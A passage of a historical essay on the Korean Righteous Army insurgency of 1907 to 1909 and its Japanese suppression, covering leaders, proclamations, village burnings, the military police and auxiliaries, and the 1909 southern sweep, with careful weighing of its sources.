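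The leaders changed more slowly. The commanders who gathered for the march on Seoul in late 1907 were all scholars or yangban, members of the hereditary elite. Thirteen of the men who surrendered in 1908 were band leaders, and nine of those were commoners. According to Suncheon City, the Japanese regarded An Kyuhong, Chŏn Haesan and Sim Namil as the leading commanders in Chŏlla in 1908–1909. An is hard to place in either class because he came from a yangban family that had lost its position, and he had worked as a hired farmhand.

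Korean textbooks have tended to describe the rising as passing from scholars to the common people. A 2025 article on those textbooks in the journal *기전문화연구* objects that the old status order had been breaking down since the seventeenth century, so many farmers may have been potential scholars themselves. The article is right to question the labels, and An's career supports its point. Still, the evidence shows that by 1909 a man could lead a band without an official career or a scholarly reputation, and that most of his followers worked on the land.

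### Two proclamations

McKenzie printed several insurgent appeals smuggled into Seoul, but only in English. He did not say who wrote them, so nobody can tie them to particular bands.

One call to arms came from a group in the provinces. The writers compared more than ten million able-bodied Koreans with 8,000 Japanese soldiers and a few thousand merchants, and asked how one man could kill a thousand. They planned for fighters disguised as beggars and traders to enter Seoul on a day still to be fixed, wreck the railway, set fire to the ports and kill Itō, Yi Wan-yong and all the Japanese. They admitted that they had no weapons. They hoped that the foreign consuls would send troops to help them, and otherwise expected to die with their country. Their example was Yi Chun, one of Kojong's envoys to The Hague, who they believed had cut himself open there in protest. He did die there, but probably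 of illness.

A group in the south wrote directly to Itō, and more calmly. It complained mainly that Japan talked of friendship but had drawn the profits out of one district after another until nothing was left. The group asked Itō to have the emperor punish the traitors in his government, to enlarge the schools and to help Korea find capable officials, so that Korea, China and Japan could stand together. If Itō refused, the group threatened to attack the railways and the Japanese settlements and appeal to the foreign powers.

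The southern writers were evidently willing to accept Japanese advice on reform if Japan stopped taking over the country. An appeal from Yi Sŏngt'aek, one of Hong Pŏmdo's officers, was less accommodating. It listed Japan's offences from the invasion of the 1590s to Kojong's abdication, then those of the Ilchinhoe and the Korean ministers who had signed the treaties.

The disbandment gave the insurgents men and guns, but their written grievances were mostly older and broader: the treaties, the abdication, the loss of land and income, and the Koreans who had gone along with these changes. Neither the two appeals in McKenzie's book nor Kim's summary of Yi's appeal lists the dissolution of the army as a grievance.

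### Recruits, money and food

A leader usually began with the people around him. In October 1906, before the disbandment, Paek Nakku raised about 200 men from the slopes of Paegun mountain, where he had been living in seclusion. According to Suncheon City, he also won over county clerks from Chinju who had just lost their posts in Japan's reform of local government. On 7 November they seized the county office at Kwangyang and took its weapons and funds. Paek's allies failed to turn up because of a mix-up over messages, and a county magistrate soon captured him.

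From 1907 newspapers helped recruit insurgents. The *Taehan Maeil Sinbo*, the Korean-language paper of the British journalist Ernest Bethell, disapproved of armed revolt and advised its readers to study and strengthen the nation. But it reported the fighting, and around the time of the march on Seoul it printed the full text of insurgent appeals four times. It sold more than 13,000 copies a day. An insurgent officer later said that many rebels had joined because of these appeals, and described a man from Yangju who read the paper, called for drink, worked himself into a rage and enlisted. The officer was a prisoner when he said this, and the Japanese were keen to blame Bethell, so his account may not be fully reliable.

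The money came largely from local people. The officer at Yanggŭn told McKenzie that in each place a rich man secretly funded one or two open rebels, who then gathered followers. The bands were only loosely connected. They had more trouble buying weapons than raising money. The district commander offered McKenzie five or ten thousand dollars, or whatever he asked, to bring in guns, but McKenzie refused.

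Some leaders also claimed public revenue, arguing that paying tax to a government of traitors was treason and that loyal subjects should pay the Righteous Army instead. Kim Yong-chan reads this mainly as a way to raise funds and deprive the government of revenue. He also reports the historian O Yŏngsŏp's view that Kojong and his circle backed the large army of late 1907, and that it could not have kept going without their support. The army's two main leaders claimed to have secret orders from Kojong, but this does not prove that he paid them.

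Villages provided the insurgents' food, and Japanese soldiers gave this as a reason for burning villages. The villagers who spoke to McKenzie denied being insurgents but did not deny having fed them.

### Targets

The bands mostly attacked targets that small groups could damage quickly. They pulled down telegraph poles and destroyed a small station on the Seoul–Pusan railway. Less than 20 miles from Seoul, a party drove off the Japanese guard at a rifle store and took the weapons. When they attacked troops, they looked for isolated detachments. At Chech'ŏn, in the central mountains, they attacked a small Japanese force from three sides at night, killed several men and forced the rest to retreat. McKenzie also heard from several independent sources that insurgents had rolled boulders down on 48 Japanese soldiers escorting supplies through a valley and killed the survivors. He thought the story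 had some basis but could not confirm it.

In the south in 1909 the groups were often smaller still. Suncheon City lists an ambush at Ssangam market on 20 April in which An Kyuhong and 20 men killed three soldiers, and an attack on 27 May in which 15 insurgents killed and robbed a Japanese mail carrier. Small bands were easier to feed and hide, and they forced the Japanese to spread out, but they were very vulnerable when the Japanese surprised them. On 30 June the military police caught about 60 insurgents in the same district and reported killing 27, although local historians warn that such reports sometimes exaggerated.

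### Violence against other Koreans

The insurgents had been killing Ilchinhoe members since at least June 1905, when Kojong responded to two attacks near Chip'yŏng and Yanggŭn by sending in troops and dismissing two magistrates who had looked on. Such attacks became much more common after the summer of 1907, and the Ilchinhoe began to organise self-defence corps. The insurgents saw these killings as executions of traitors, but many of the victims were ordinary members in country towns who had no say in what the society's leaders arranged with Japan.

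Ilchinhoe members cut off their topknots when they joined, so short hair became dangerous. Before McKenzie left Seoul, a servant he had just hired backed out, saying the insurgents would kill him for his hair. They were rumoured to be killing every man without a topknot, which was probably an exaggeration. Short hair was a very poor guide to a man's politics, since Sunjong himself had just had his topknot cut off on his cabinet's advice.

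Other Koreans faced demands for shelter, arms and money. At Yanggŭn, McKenzie heard insurgents quarrelling through the night with townspeople who were afraid to let them in. Near Chech'ŏn, a party had come through demanding weapons two days before he arrived. In 1905 two Seoul papers, the *Taehan Maeil Sinbo* and the *Hwangsŏng Sinmun*, had complained that men calling themselves righteous armies were taking money, crops and guns like robbers. The Japanese army claimed that all of them were after fame or profit. That is hard to reconcile with men staying in the field for years with rusty guns, but some bandits certainly did use the name.

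Some commanders tried to stop the plundering. Korean biographies of An Kyuhong report that he took over his band by killing its previous leader, who had been robbing villagers. Elsewhere, villagers and insurgents sometimes deeply distrusted each other. The insurgents at Yanggŭn believed that the village where they had lost their fight had betrayed them to the Japanese. Other villagers had lost their homes because the Japanese held them responsible for telegraph poles that the insurgents had torn down.

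## How did the Japanese army fight in 1907 and early 1908?

When the insurgency began, Japan had one division in Korea, the 13th. By the summer of 1908 it had the equivalent of about two. The first reinforcement was an infantry brigade from Kokura, in south-western Japan, which Itō requested on 21 July 1907 while crowds in Seoul were protesting against Kojong's abdication. A cavalry regiment followed in October, and two more infantry regiments, from Kumamoto and Asahikawa, in May 1908.

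Japan sent these troops in instalments because it had not expected a long war. Shin Chang-u's study of how Japanese newspapers portrayed the insurgents, *朝鮮「暴徒」像の形成* (2022), finds that Itō and the *Yomiuri Shimbun* were optimistic in 1907, and that the newspaper's writers thought about one division would be enough. Shin links the May reinforcement to a surge of attacks after March 1908, when Koreans in San Francisco killed Durham Stevens, an American who had advised the Korean government on foreign affairs. The news may have encouraged the insurgents, but the fighting was already growing. The garrison army recorded 223 clashes in the last three months of 1907, 318 in the first three months of 1908 and 358 in the next three.

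### Hasegawa's proclamation

In early September 1907 Hasegawa, acting as resident general in Itō's absence, issued a proclamation to the Korean people. In the English text that McKenzie printed, Hasegawa claimed to be acting for the Korean emperor and described the insurgents as law-breakers who murdered, robbed and burned while posing as patriots. He promised to pardon men who had joined by mistake and surrendered promptly, and offered a handsome reward to anyone who seized an insurgent or informed on one. Anyone who willingly joined the insurgents, sheltered them or hid weapons would face severe punishment, along with his whole village.

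Villagers could hardly refuse food to armed men, but one household that gave it could bring punishment on all the others. Near Ich'ŏn, south-east of Seoul, soldiers apparently went further than the proclamation. Villagers said the soldiers also punished people for telegraph poles that insurgents had pulled down, a punishment in line with the military regulations of 1904.

The *Korea Daily News*, Bethell's English-language paper, reported that Hasegawa had ordered the destruction of every village where there had been a rising. His proclamation said only that guilty villages would be "punished with rigour" and did not mention burning. A man who reached Seoul from the Ch'ungju area on 10 September had already seen about 20 miles of road near Chech'ŏn with every house burned. In this district, at least, Hasegawa was more likely approving what the troops were already doing. Shin, however, treats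 the proclamation as the start of the army's village burning, killing of prisoners and sexual violence.

The offer of pardon evidently did not bring in enough men. In December 1907, according to Suncheon City, the Japanese had an edict issued on surrender and pardon and sent commissioners to every province to persuade insurgents to give up. Garrisons, military police and local offices all accepted surrenders. In May 1908 the *Yomiuri* complained that men surrendered in the morning and rebelled again in the evening, and called for the severest measures.

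### Encirclements

McKenzie learned the army's plan from the Japanese colonel at Ch'ungju, a walled town about four days' journey from Seoul. Two bodies of troops were to advance from opposite sides, form a ring around the insurgents and gradually drive them towards the centre. The colonel showed him maps with Japanese positions marked in red. McKenzie saw that the Japanese had not yet occupied the country between Chech'ŏn and Wŏnju, so he went there to look for insurgents. The people who lived there probably knew about the gap too, since a foreign correspondent could find it on a map.

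Encirclement works best against a force that stays together, but the Korean bands could scatter and had no base they needed to defend. According to Japanese military police records, insurgents chased south reappeared in the north, and those driven out of a village went into the hills and looked like everyone else. A tighter encirclement would have required far more men than Japan had in Korea.

The army therefore divided its troops into smaller units. In February 1908 it split the 14th Regiment into 15 detachments for South Chŏlla. Suncheon City reports that the Japanese killed the commanders Ki Samyŏn, Kim Chun and Kim Yul and about 750 of their followers, and captured some 700 more. The army also needed people who knew the country, so in November 1907 it took 250 men from the one Korean battalion that Japan had kept in Seoul and sent them out as guides, interpreters and secret agents.

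Small detachments were better at finding insurgents, but officers had trouble keeping them disciplined. This was one reason Japan turned to the military police, and it may also help explain some of the crimes villagers reported.

### The road to Chech'ŏn

The villages nearest Seoul on McKenzie's route were prosperous, and the war had hardly touched them. The destruction began in the valley leading to Ich'ŏn. From there to Ch'ungju, nearly half the villages on his direct route were in ruins. Between Ch'ungju and Chech'ŏn, a day's journey across the mountains, about four-fifths had burned down. These are a traveller's estimates, as he did not list the villages. They also describe the roads along which troops marched, so villages further away may have suffered less.

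The first ruined village he entered had contained 70 or 80 houses. No wall was standing, and even the storage jars and earthen fireplaces were broken. The villagers were building straw shelters before winter while their crops stood uncut. Ich'ŏn itself was almost deserted. In Ch'ungju and Wŏnju nearly all the women and children had gone, and many of the shops barricaded by their owners had been broken into.

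Chech'ŏn had been a town of 2,000 to 3,000 people and a favourite resort of high officials. McKenzie found rows of ash heaps, with a Japanese flag and a sentry on a hillock above them. Only the magistrate's office and an image of Buddha had survived. People told him that the Japanese had burned the town as an example after insurgents attacked a detachment there, and that soldiers had piled up goods to feed the flames. They also said that five men, a woman and a child, all wounded, had been left behind and died in the fire.

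He estimated that burning, or fear of the soldiers, had driven between 10,000 and 20,000 people into the hills in this one district. The figure is plausible, though he did not explain it. If a village of 70 houses held about 350 people, 30 such villages and Chech'ŏn would account for some 13,000.

McKenzie saw the ruins and the empty towns, but he did not witness the burnings or shootings himself and relied on what people told him. Villagers near Ich'ŏn said that the troops had burned eight villages and shot an old man who clung to a soldier's foot and begged him to spare his house. They said soldiers had also shot a young man cutting grass, whose knife one of them took for a weapon, and another man who ran into the flames to save his family's records. In another hamlet, where two houses were still standing, people said that soldiers had shot one owner's ten-year-old daughter and then agreed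 to leave the houses alone. McKenzie photographed the girl's mother.

Church elders told McKenzie that one soldier had raped a gardener's wife while another guarded the door with a fixed bayonet. He heard similar stories elsewhere, but judged that such crimes were not numerous and that only exceptional parties of troops committed them. He still thought they caused much of the flight to the hills. His restraint on this point makes the rest of his account more credible.

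The best confirmation is *Chōsen bōto tōbatsushi*, the Japanese garrison headquarters' own history of the campaign, which acknowledges that troops burned whole villages under Hasegawa's proclamation and left the country around Chech'ŏn almost entirely scorched. This makes it very hard to dismiss the burning as accidental or as the work of a few undisciplined men, though the history does not confirm each killing that McKenzie heard about.

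### The wounded and the prisoners

The most detailed testimony about wounded men concerns the two insurgents left behind after the fight near Yanggŭn. Villagers told McKenzie that one had been shot in the cheek and the other in the shoulder. They were unarmed and could only make sounds like animals. Japanese soldiers stabbed them with bayonets until they died, and the villagers buried them.

McKenzie concluded from such stories that in very many fights, though not all, the Japanese systematically killed the wounded and those who surrendered. He also noted that many Japanese battle reports listed Korean dead but no wounded or prisoners. The cable summary in *Korean Insurgents* (1908), based on an official Japanese statement, likewise gives only deaths. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because the insurgents could carry off many of their wounded, as they did at Yanggŭn, and a brief report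 might leave out prisoners. The roughly 700 captives in South Chŏlla show that by early 1908 Japanese troops were not killing every man they caught.

Other reports describe killings after capture. In September 1907 the *Korea Daily News* reported, citing a European source, that troops near Suwŏn had surrounded 30 insurgents, shot them although they offered no resistance, and beheaded two more. It also described an officer driving his sword into two dying men after a firing squad had shot them. Koreans told McKenzie of this practice so often that an Englishman living near a Japanese post attended an execution to check. He saw a soldier trip the bound prisoner and hit him with a rifle butt, but nobody cut the body afterwards.

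The newspaper reported that on 26 September soldiers arrested Yi Namgyu, a former high official, at Yesan, shot most of the relatives and servants who followed him, and then put him against a post and shot him. Kim In-sik (2019), in *'평촌리의 화'와 홍주의병*, confirms the date and the arrest but finds that Japanese soldiers killed Yi and his son with blades near a river at Onyang. Two servants had followed as porters; one died and the other barely survived.

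It was less reliable on who burned Chinch'ŏn, a town south of Seoul. On 12 September it reported that insurgents had driven out 50 Japanese soldiers on Monday, 9 September, and burned the entire town because the townsmen had supplied the soldiers. On 24 September it printed a letter from a foreigner who blamed 27 Japanese soldiers for burning 65 houses there that same day. The foreigner had seen the ashes, but apparently not the fire. Both sides may have burned houses that day, or one of the reports may have blamed the wrong side.

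Son Key-young (2019), in *기억의 사각지대에서 잊힌 홀로코스트*, argues that Japan killed insurgents and civilians on a large scale because it had incomplete control of Korea and was fighting an asymmetric war. This fits events around Chech'ŏn, where the army could not catch the bands and punished the villages near them instead. Son's comparison of the killing to the Holocaust is much weaker, because Japan offered insurgents a pardon and was trying to make Koreans submit rather than exterminate them.

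### What the Japanese and their defenders answered

Japanese officials mostly replied that the insurgents were criminals. The colonel at Ch'ungju told McKenzie that he was fighting "mere robbers". A Tokyo cable in the Rangitikei Advocate's *Trouble in Korea* (1907) reported that insurgents had given up organised resistance, and that they had cruelly tortured and killed 17 unarmed Japanese and mutilated the corpses. Japanese newspapers carried many such stories. Shin observes that these stories presented Japanese settlers as the victims and helped to justify the army's violence.

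There was some truth in this, as the killings of Ilchinhoe members and the complaints of plunder show. The *Korea Daily News* itself admitted that insurgents were burning houses and killing people, although it accused the Japanese of starting it. The foreigner who wrote about Chinch'ŏn considered the insurgents well disciplined but reported that they had beaten a rich man for refusing to help them. Japanese soldiers then occupied the man's house and left it filthy.

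But the reply does not justify burning villages, because if the insurgents were robbers who preyed on farmers, the army was destroying their victims' homes. Not everyone on the Japanese side considered the campaign ordinary police work, either. Shortly before McKenzie left Seoul, a leading Japanese figure there who was a close associate of Itō told him that the people of the eastern mountains had seen few Japanese soldiers and had to learn how strong Japan was.

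The other reply was that the critics exaggerated. Early in his 1920 book, McKenzie quoted the British writer Lancelot Lawton, who complained that the Japanese press had answered specific charges with the single word "lies". Some foreigners also defended Japan. The best known was George Trumbull Ladd, an American philosopher who visited Korea in the spring of 1907 as the guest of Itō, whose policy he defended in *In Korea with Marquis Ito* (1908). Ladd left Korea before the army was disbanded, so he could not dispute McKenzie's account of Chech'ŏn from his own observation. McKenzie probably meant Ladd when he wrote of a distinguished visitor who admitted to meeting only the Koreans his Japanese guides brought him.

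Missionaries could have settled more of these questions, since many lived outside Seoul. According to McKenzie, many were indignant but advised patience because they believed the abuses would soon end. This left few independent public accounts. Most of them support what McKenzie wrote about the burning, and some also support the charge that troops killed captives.

### The prosecutions of Ernest Bethell

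The Residency-General made such accounts harder to obtain. In September 1907 it notified the British consulate that foreigners should not travel in the disturbed districts. Travel there was dangerous, and somebody shot at McKenzie near Wŏnju, but the restriction also kept witnesses away. The news officials released in Seoul was fragmentary and played down the rising.

Bethell was harder to control. As a British subject he came under British consular courts, so neither Japan nor the Korean government could simply prosecute him. McKenzie reports that the Japanese instead tampered with his mail, threatened his servants and launched a competing English paper under Zumoto, a member of Itō's staff. They also asked the British government to suppress his papers.

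On Saturday 12 October 1907 Bethell received a summons for the following Monday. Cockburn, the consul general, tried him for conduct likely to cause a breach of the peace. There were no English lawyers in Seoul, and Bethell had no time to bring one from Shanghai or Kobe. Six of the eight articles in the case dealt with the fighting, including the reports on Chinch'ŏn, Suwŏn and Yi Namgyu. Bethell asked who had instigated the prosecution, but Cockburn disallowed the question.

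A Residency-General official testified that Bethell's two papers had caused the ill feeling between Koreans and Japanese. The Anglican bishop, Turner, told the court that Korean hostility to the Japanese was very widespread. Newspapers seem unlikely to have been the main cause where soldiers had burned people's houses. Cockburn convicted Bethell and ordered him to give security of £300 for six months' good behaviour. The *Korea Daily News* responded that it would print no more reports of Japanese reverses during that time.

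Britain had meanwhile tightened the law. A 1907 order, printed in the Gazette, replaced an older article and made it an offence for anyone under the British courts in China and Korea to publish seditious matter, which included anything "calculated to excite tumult or disorder". When Bethell's Korean-language paper resumed its attacks in 1908, the British government used the new article. It sent Judge Bourne from Shanghai to hear the case, and a Japanese official named Miura was the nominal complainant.

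This time Bethell had a barrister, who argued that Japan had no legal control over Korea, according to the Taranaki Daily News's *Korean Affairs* (1908). Bourne sentenced Bethell to three weeks' imprisonment and warned him that another offence would mean deportation. *The Far East* (1908), a report from Hong Kong in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, adds that Bethell offered to serve his sentence at the consulate, but a British warship took him to gaol in Shanghai. Koreans sent flowers before he left.

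Hansard (1908) records the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, defending Bethell's prosecution in the House of Commons on 2 July. Grey acknowledged that Japan had drawn attention to Bethell, but said that complaints had also come from non-Japanese sources. He thought it made no difference whether Japan controlled the Korean government. Under the definition he cited, the question was whether the articles would excite disorder, so the conviction is no evidence that Bethell's reports were false.

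### Did the burnings make rebels?

McKenzie wrote that the Japanese were turning "hundreds of quiet families into rebels". The *Korea Daily News* and its foreign correspondent made the same claim. This is plausible because a farmer with no house and no safe place to work had less to lose by joining a band. Burning houses also destroyed the written family records that gave a household its standing. One man asked McKenzie what use it was to rebuild when his family no longer had a name.

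McKenzie saw that people were angry about the burnings and assumed they would join the fighters, but most of those he met in the ruins were building shelters or hiding. If he was right that the fighters were mostly townsmen from Seoul, the burnings had produced few recruits by the time of his journey.

Fighting increased over the next nine months, and a large majority of the insurgents who surrendered in 1908 were farmers. Both facts are consistent with his prediction but do not prove it, because more Japanese troops looking for insurgents would also have produced more clashes, and farmers had other reasons to fight. A proper test would compare enlistment in burned villages with enlistment in similar villages that the army spared, but the surviving accounts do not make this possible.

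The burnings also made people afraid to help. Soldiers had burned a few houses at Yanggŭn a week before the townspeople there argued with the insurgents about shelter. They had spared a house flying a Christian cross, so nearly everyone then pasted a paper cross on the door. Collective punishment probably gave the insurgents some recruits but made it harder for them to find shelter, and the second effect mattered more as winter came on.

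## How did military police and Korean auxiliaries change the war in 1908 and 1909?

In October 1907 Hasegawa, the garrison commander, wrote to Terauchi Masatake, the Japanese war minister, about soldiers who had run riot in P'yŏngyang, Ŭiju and elsewhere. He said the army had spread one regiment over 50 or 60 places to hunt small bands, and officers could not keep discipline among men so scattered. He wanted to concentrate the troops again and stamp out the rising quickly.

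Large forces had already failed to trap the bands in the central mountains, and Japan had few soldiers to spare. Its army was expanding and reorganising after the war with Russia, and it struggled even to decide which troops to send to Korea. On 9 October the *Chōsen shinpō*, a Japanese newspaper, reported that army leaders had considered Itō's views and would enlarge the kempeitai instead of sending more troops. Japan did send two more regiments the following May, but by then the kempeitai had grown several times over.

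The kempeitai's own history argues that kempei could be deployed more precisely than soldiers. The force had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument was reasonable, since kempei were trained for police work and accustomed to manning small stations.

### Akashi's posts

Major General Akashi Motojirō took over the kempeitai in October 1907, on Terauchi's recommendation. That month an imperial ordinance made public order its main duty in Korea and placed it under the resident general, though the garrison commander could also direct its police work. Its strength rose from 288 to 782 almost at once and reached 2,000 in March 1908. Some of the money for this expansion came from merging the Residency-General's police into the Korean police in November 1907. Itō arranged with the Japanese finance minister to spend the saving, more than 400,000 yen, on the kempeitai.

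| Police forces in Korea | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese kempei | 797 | 2,398 | 2,431 |
| Korean auxiliaries under the kempeitai | none | 4,234 | 4,392 |
| Kempeitai total | 797 | 6,632 | 6,823 |
| Japanese in the civil police | 1,513 | 1,656 | 2,016 |
| Koreans in the civil police | 2,242 | 2,731 | 3,299 |

Akashi cared at least as much about where these men were stationed as about how many he had, and he told Terauchi that he wanted "a dense surveillance network" of four or five hundred places. Itō had cut the kempeitai to 32 branch stations in 1906, but it had slightly more than 200 posts in June 1908, 453 by August, and eventually about 500. The civil police already had about 450 stations, so the total number of police posts nearly doubled within two years, although some of the new ones were probably in the same towns as the old.

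If the kempeitai had divided its men equally among 453 posts, each post would have had about 15, five of them Japanese. The real average must have been lower, because some men worked at headquarters. A post that small could not defeat a large band by itself. But its men stayed in one district, so unlike a passing column, they could learn who lived there and act on a report the same day. They were also close to the villages where the insurgents got their food.

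From late 1908 the kempeitai clashed with insurgents more often than the garrison army did. The civil police mostly did reconnaissance. In May 1908 the garrison commander took temporary command of all three forces, and for some months their representatives met daily at army headquarters to share what they knew about the insurgents.

### Why Akashi wanted Koreans

Akashi needed men who spoke Korean and knew the hill paths, and he wanted about 4,000 of them. The Japanese had already tried using such men on a small scale, with the 250 guards sent out from Seoul and units of 50 to 100 Korean patrolmen who served under Japanese army command between September 1907 and February 1908.

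In 1896 he had toured Taiwan, which Japan had just acquired, and French Indochina. He saw how useful local soldiers were to a foreign government, because they knew the country and its customs and cost much less than troops from home. His letters to Terauchi about the Korean auxiliaries often cited the French example. The Korean scheme was cheaper still for Japan, because the Korean government was to pay for recruiting them.

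A meeting at the Residency-General approved the plan on 2 May 1908. Akashi reported that nobody had objected, but officials disagreed about who should command the new men. Matsui Shigeru, the Japanese head of the Korean government's police bureau, wanted to attach them to the Korean patrolmen. Akashi thought this was dangerous because he believed a colonial power should watch the proportion of local men to its own. He wanted Japanese military police to supervise the auxiliaries directly. Itō sided with him, largely because the civil police would have needed many new inspectors from Japan.

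In 1908 the kempeitai had fewer than two Korean auxiliaries for each Japanese member. If the same men had joined the civil police, Koreans would have outnumbered Japanese there by more than four to one. Akashi could therefore deploy thousands of Koreans and still have enough Japanese in the force to watch them.

He also told Itō that the scheme would give work to soldiers of the dissolved Korean army. These men could handle a rifle and many had lost their income, so insurgents might recruit any whom the kempeitai did not hire. It is not clear how many of the auxiliaries were former soldiers. The kempeitai took on more than 3,000 men in June 1908 alone, which left little time to check their loyalty.

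Cho Chaegon, in an article on how the Korean and Japanese authorities suppressed the insurgents, finds countless cases of auxiliaries running away. But their total rose slightly between 1908 and 1909, so the kempeitai evidently replaced them. The auxiliaries also quarrelled with the Korean patrolmen. When Korean ministers raised this with Itō in June 1908, he proposed to leave the fighting to the kempeitai and have it help the civil police deal with looting and sabotage only when they asked.

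The auxiliaries' main contribution was probably information. A Japanese kempei who spoke no Korean could not question a villager without help. Cho writes that spies played a large part in the suppression, as did reports from township heads, village heads and ordinary residents. Informers took a serious risk, because the insurgents deliberately killed people who helped the Japanese. A nearby post gave informers some protection and somewhere to go.

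### Surrender and pardon

The authorities also tried to persuade insurgents to go home under the surrender edict of December 1907. Of the 8,728 who had surrendered by October 1908, about 3,600 did so at garrisons, kempeitai posts or local offices rather than at police stations. Cho describes how the Korean government combined the offer with threats, posting large rewards, punishing people who helped the insurgents and imposing heavy sentences on captured men.

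An insurgent considering surrender could not be sure how the authorities would treat him. In January 1908 the *Taehan Maeil Sinbo* reported that patrolmen and military police (kempei), who took orders from different superiors, were at odds over men who had surrendered. Some insurgents may have decided not to surrender because they feared that one force would ignore a promise made by the other.

The scheme is hard to assess because the total does not show how many men later rejoined a band, or how many had been active fighters. The fighting was also heaviest in the spring of 1908, several months after the edict, so the offer had not stopped the war from growing. It was least successful in South Chŏlla, where few men surrendered to the police. Suncheon City counts just 14 at the Sunch'ŏn station. Even after the army killed many insurgents in the province early that year, few of the rest surrendered.

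### The self-defence bands

In November 1907 the Korean interior ministry began organising self-defence bands in the townships to count households and collect private weapons under the supervision of the kempeitai and the civil police. If the bands had worked, every township would have had people to watch for insurgents at little cost to Japan.

The Ilchinhoe ran the self-defence bands, which largely undermined them. Many villagers disliked the society, and insurgents might treat anyone who joined a band as a traitor. Christians also obstructed the bands. Other local leaders were reluctant to replace the Ilchinhoe. Since 1906 the Residency-General had been trying to build a system of township heads around large landowners friendly to Japan, but few wanted the job, partly because insurgents went to township heads for money. By the end of 1908 the self-defence bands had ceased to function.

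In Naju, in South Chŏlla, the local elite found a way to avoid forming a self-defence band. According to Ha Wŏnho, the leading families of hereditary county clerks founded a county association on 25 February 1909, with stated aims that included spreading education and developing industry. Ha argues that the clerks' real aim was to put off Japanese officials who were demanding a band, while avoiding a fight with the insurgents. These families had suffered in the rising of 1896 and did not want to repeat the experience. The insurgents were surprisingly lenient towards them and had even invited them to join, and some of the clerks secretly helped. The association's founding date suggests that some local officials were still pressing for bands after the national scheme had collapsed.

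The auxiliaries faced the same hatred as members of the self-defence bands but were better protected, because they served from an armed post alongside Japanese military police (kempei). Band members had to go on living in villages that insurgents might visit at night.

### The south-west before the sweep

In June 1908 Muta Keikurō, the garrison army's chief of staff, predicted that the resistance would be under control in June or July, but he was badly wrong about Chŏlla. Hong Yŏnggi calculates that the province's share of the insurgents who fought the Japanese rose from 24.7 per cent in 1908 to 59.9 per cent in 1909. Its share of clashes in 1909 was well below that, so a clash there involved about 70 per cent more insurgents on average than one elsewhere. Some bands in Chŏlla could still fight as units while those in most of the country were breaking up.

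The kempeitai seems to have had less effect there in 1908. Suncheon City lists the clashes around Sunch'ŏn from March of that year, and Japanese garrisons and police patrols fought nearly all of them. The kempeitai first appears in the list in January 1909. The clashes recorded for 1908 killed 40 insurgents, 25 of them in June, when the Japanese surprised two bands within a fortnight. Most of the other fights killed three men or fewer. The insurgents could survive such small encounters for a long time, but they lost heavily when the Japanese found them first.

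Maps helped the Japanese find the insurgents. *The Battle Maps in the Journal of Armed Forces of Japanese Army* (2012) examines the field journal of the Japanese 14th Infantry, which fought in the south-west. It finds that the troops used hand copies of secret 1:50,000 military maps, and it credits these maps with an overwhelming victory. The maps must have been a great help to soldiers who did not know the country, but they could not show which houses were hiding insurgents, and the 14th had been fighting in South Chŏlla since early 1908 without ending the rising.

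In April 1909 the Japanese army sent two battalions, from Kwangju and Namwŏn, into the Sunch'ŏn and Posŏng districts to catch An Kyuhong, but they failed. In May the province's police chiefs met and decided to send disguised scouts to look for the bases of An and three other leaders, Chŏn Haesan, Sim Namil and Yang Sanggi. This also failed, and the Japanese planned a much larger operation.

### The Great Southern Suppression

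The Japanese called the operation the great suppression of "rioters" in southern Korea. Shin explains that the army formed a special force of two infantry regiments for it in May 1909. Each regiment had three battalions, and each battalion drew its men from the four regiments of a single division in Japan. The army thus avoided taking a whole regiment from any division, but many of the soldiers had never served together. Naval forces also took part. South Chŏlla has a long coast and many islands, so ships could presumably block escape routes that troops on land could not reach.

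The plan called for two months of thorough searching. According to Suncheon City, the authorities also drew up registers of all men between the ages of 20 and 60, which soldiers and police could consult at any time. In 1907 an insurgent who reached a village could pass as one of its farmers. With a register, a searcher could ask why a man was missing from his home or why a stranger was staying there. The authorities also encouraged people to inform on insurgents, and in some areas pressed for this at meetings of township heads.

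The sweep took place in September and October 1909. Hwang Hyŏn, a Korean scholar who lived in the province and chronicled these years, wrote that soldiers took separate roads and closed in from every side like a net. They then searched each village house by house and killed anyone who seemed at all suspicious.

The Japanese count for September, reproduced by Suncheon City, gives some idea of how this worked in practice.

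| Police district | Clashes | Insurgents active (estimate) | Killed | Wounded | Captured | Guns taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwangju | 16 | 230 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Naju | 3 | 133 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mokp'o | 3 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Sunch'ŏn | 18 | 559 | 26 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Changhŭng | 1 | 40 | 59 | 2 | 160 | 101 |
| Cheju | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 1,013 | 89 | 12 | 191 | 137 |

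More than half of the estimated insurgents were in the Sunch'ŏn district, but Changhŭng had the most dead and captured. Only one clash and 40 active insurgents were recorded there, yet 59 people were killed and 160 captured. Most of these people cannot have been among the 40. Searches of villages and hiding places probably account for many of the arrests, though the 101 guns suggest that many of those caught were fighters. Ordinary combat does not easily explain why 59 people were killed and only two wounded, but these figures fit Hwang's description of soldiers killing suspects on the spot.

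By the end of the operation the Japanese had killed about 500 people and captured about 2,000. Hwang wrote that thousands died. He could not have counted them, but the lower figure may leave out villagers whom nobody recorded as insurgents. Even the lower figures total about two and a half times the number of insurgents the Japanese thought were active in September. Either the Japanese had greatly underestimated the bands, or they were also arresting former insurgents, suppliers and people with no connection to the war. All of these are likely, because searchers were acting on lists and denunciations.

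The leaders were soon captured or killed, or they surrendered. Suncheon City dates An Kyuhong's capture to 25 September. Cho Kyŏngwŏn was captured the same day with 16 followers, and Pak Tongju four days later with 25. Im Ch'angmo died fighting in October. O Yonggi surrendered on 15 October, and two more leaders came in with their men over the next few weeks. Hardly anyone in this district had accepted the offer of surrender in 1908, so the cordon had evidently made it more attractive.

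The Japanese put about 600 of the prisoners to work widening the road from Haenam to Hadong, across the south of the province. The wider road, which became known as the "rioters' road", would let troops move faster if fighting started again.

A few insurgents escaped. Kang Ŭiyŏn's band was still active in November 1909. The Japanese believed only four or five leading figures had survived. Yi Kison fled to Kando, a region of Manchuria with many Korean settlers, but his plans there failed and he returned to hide in the mountains of North Chŏlla. Kang Sŭngu hid in a cave with the help of a former pupil until the authorities found him in 1921.

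### Which methods reduced the fighting?

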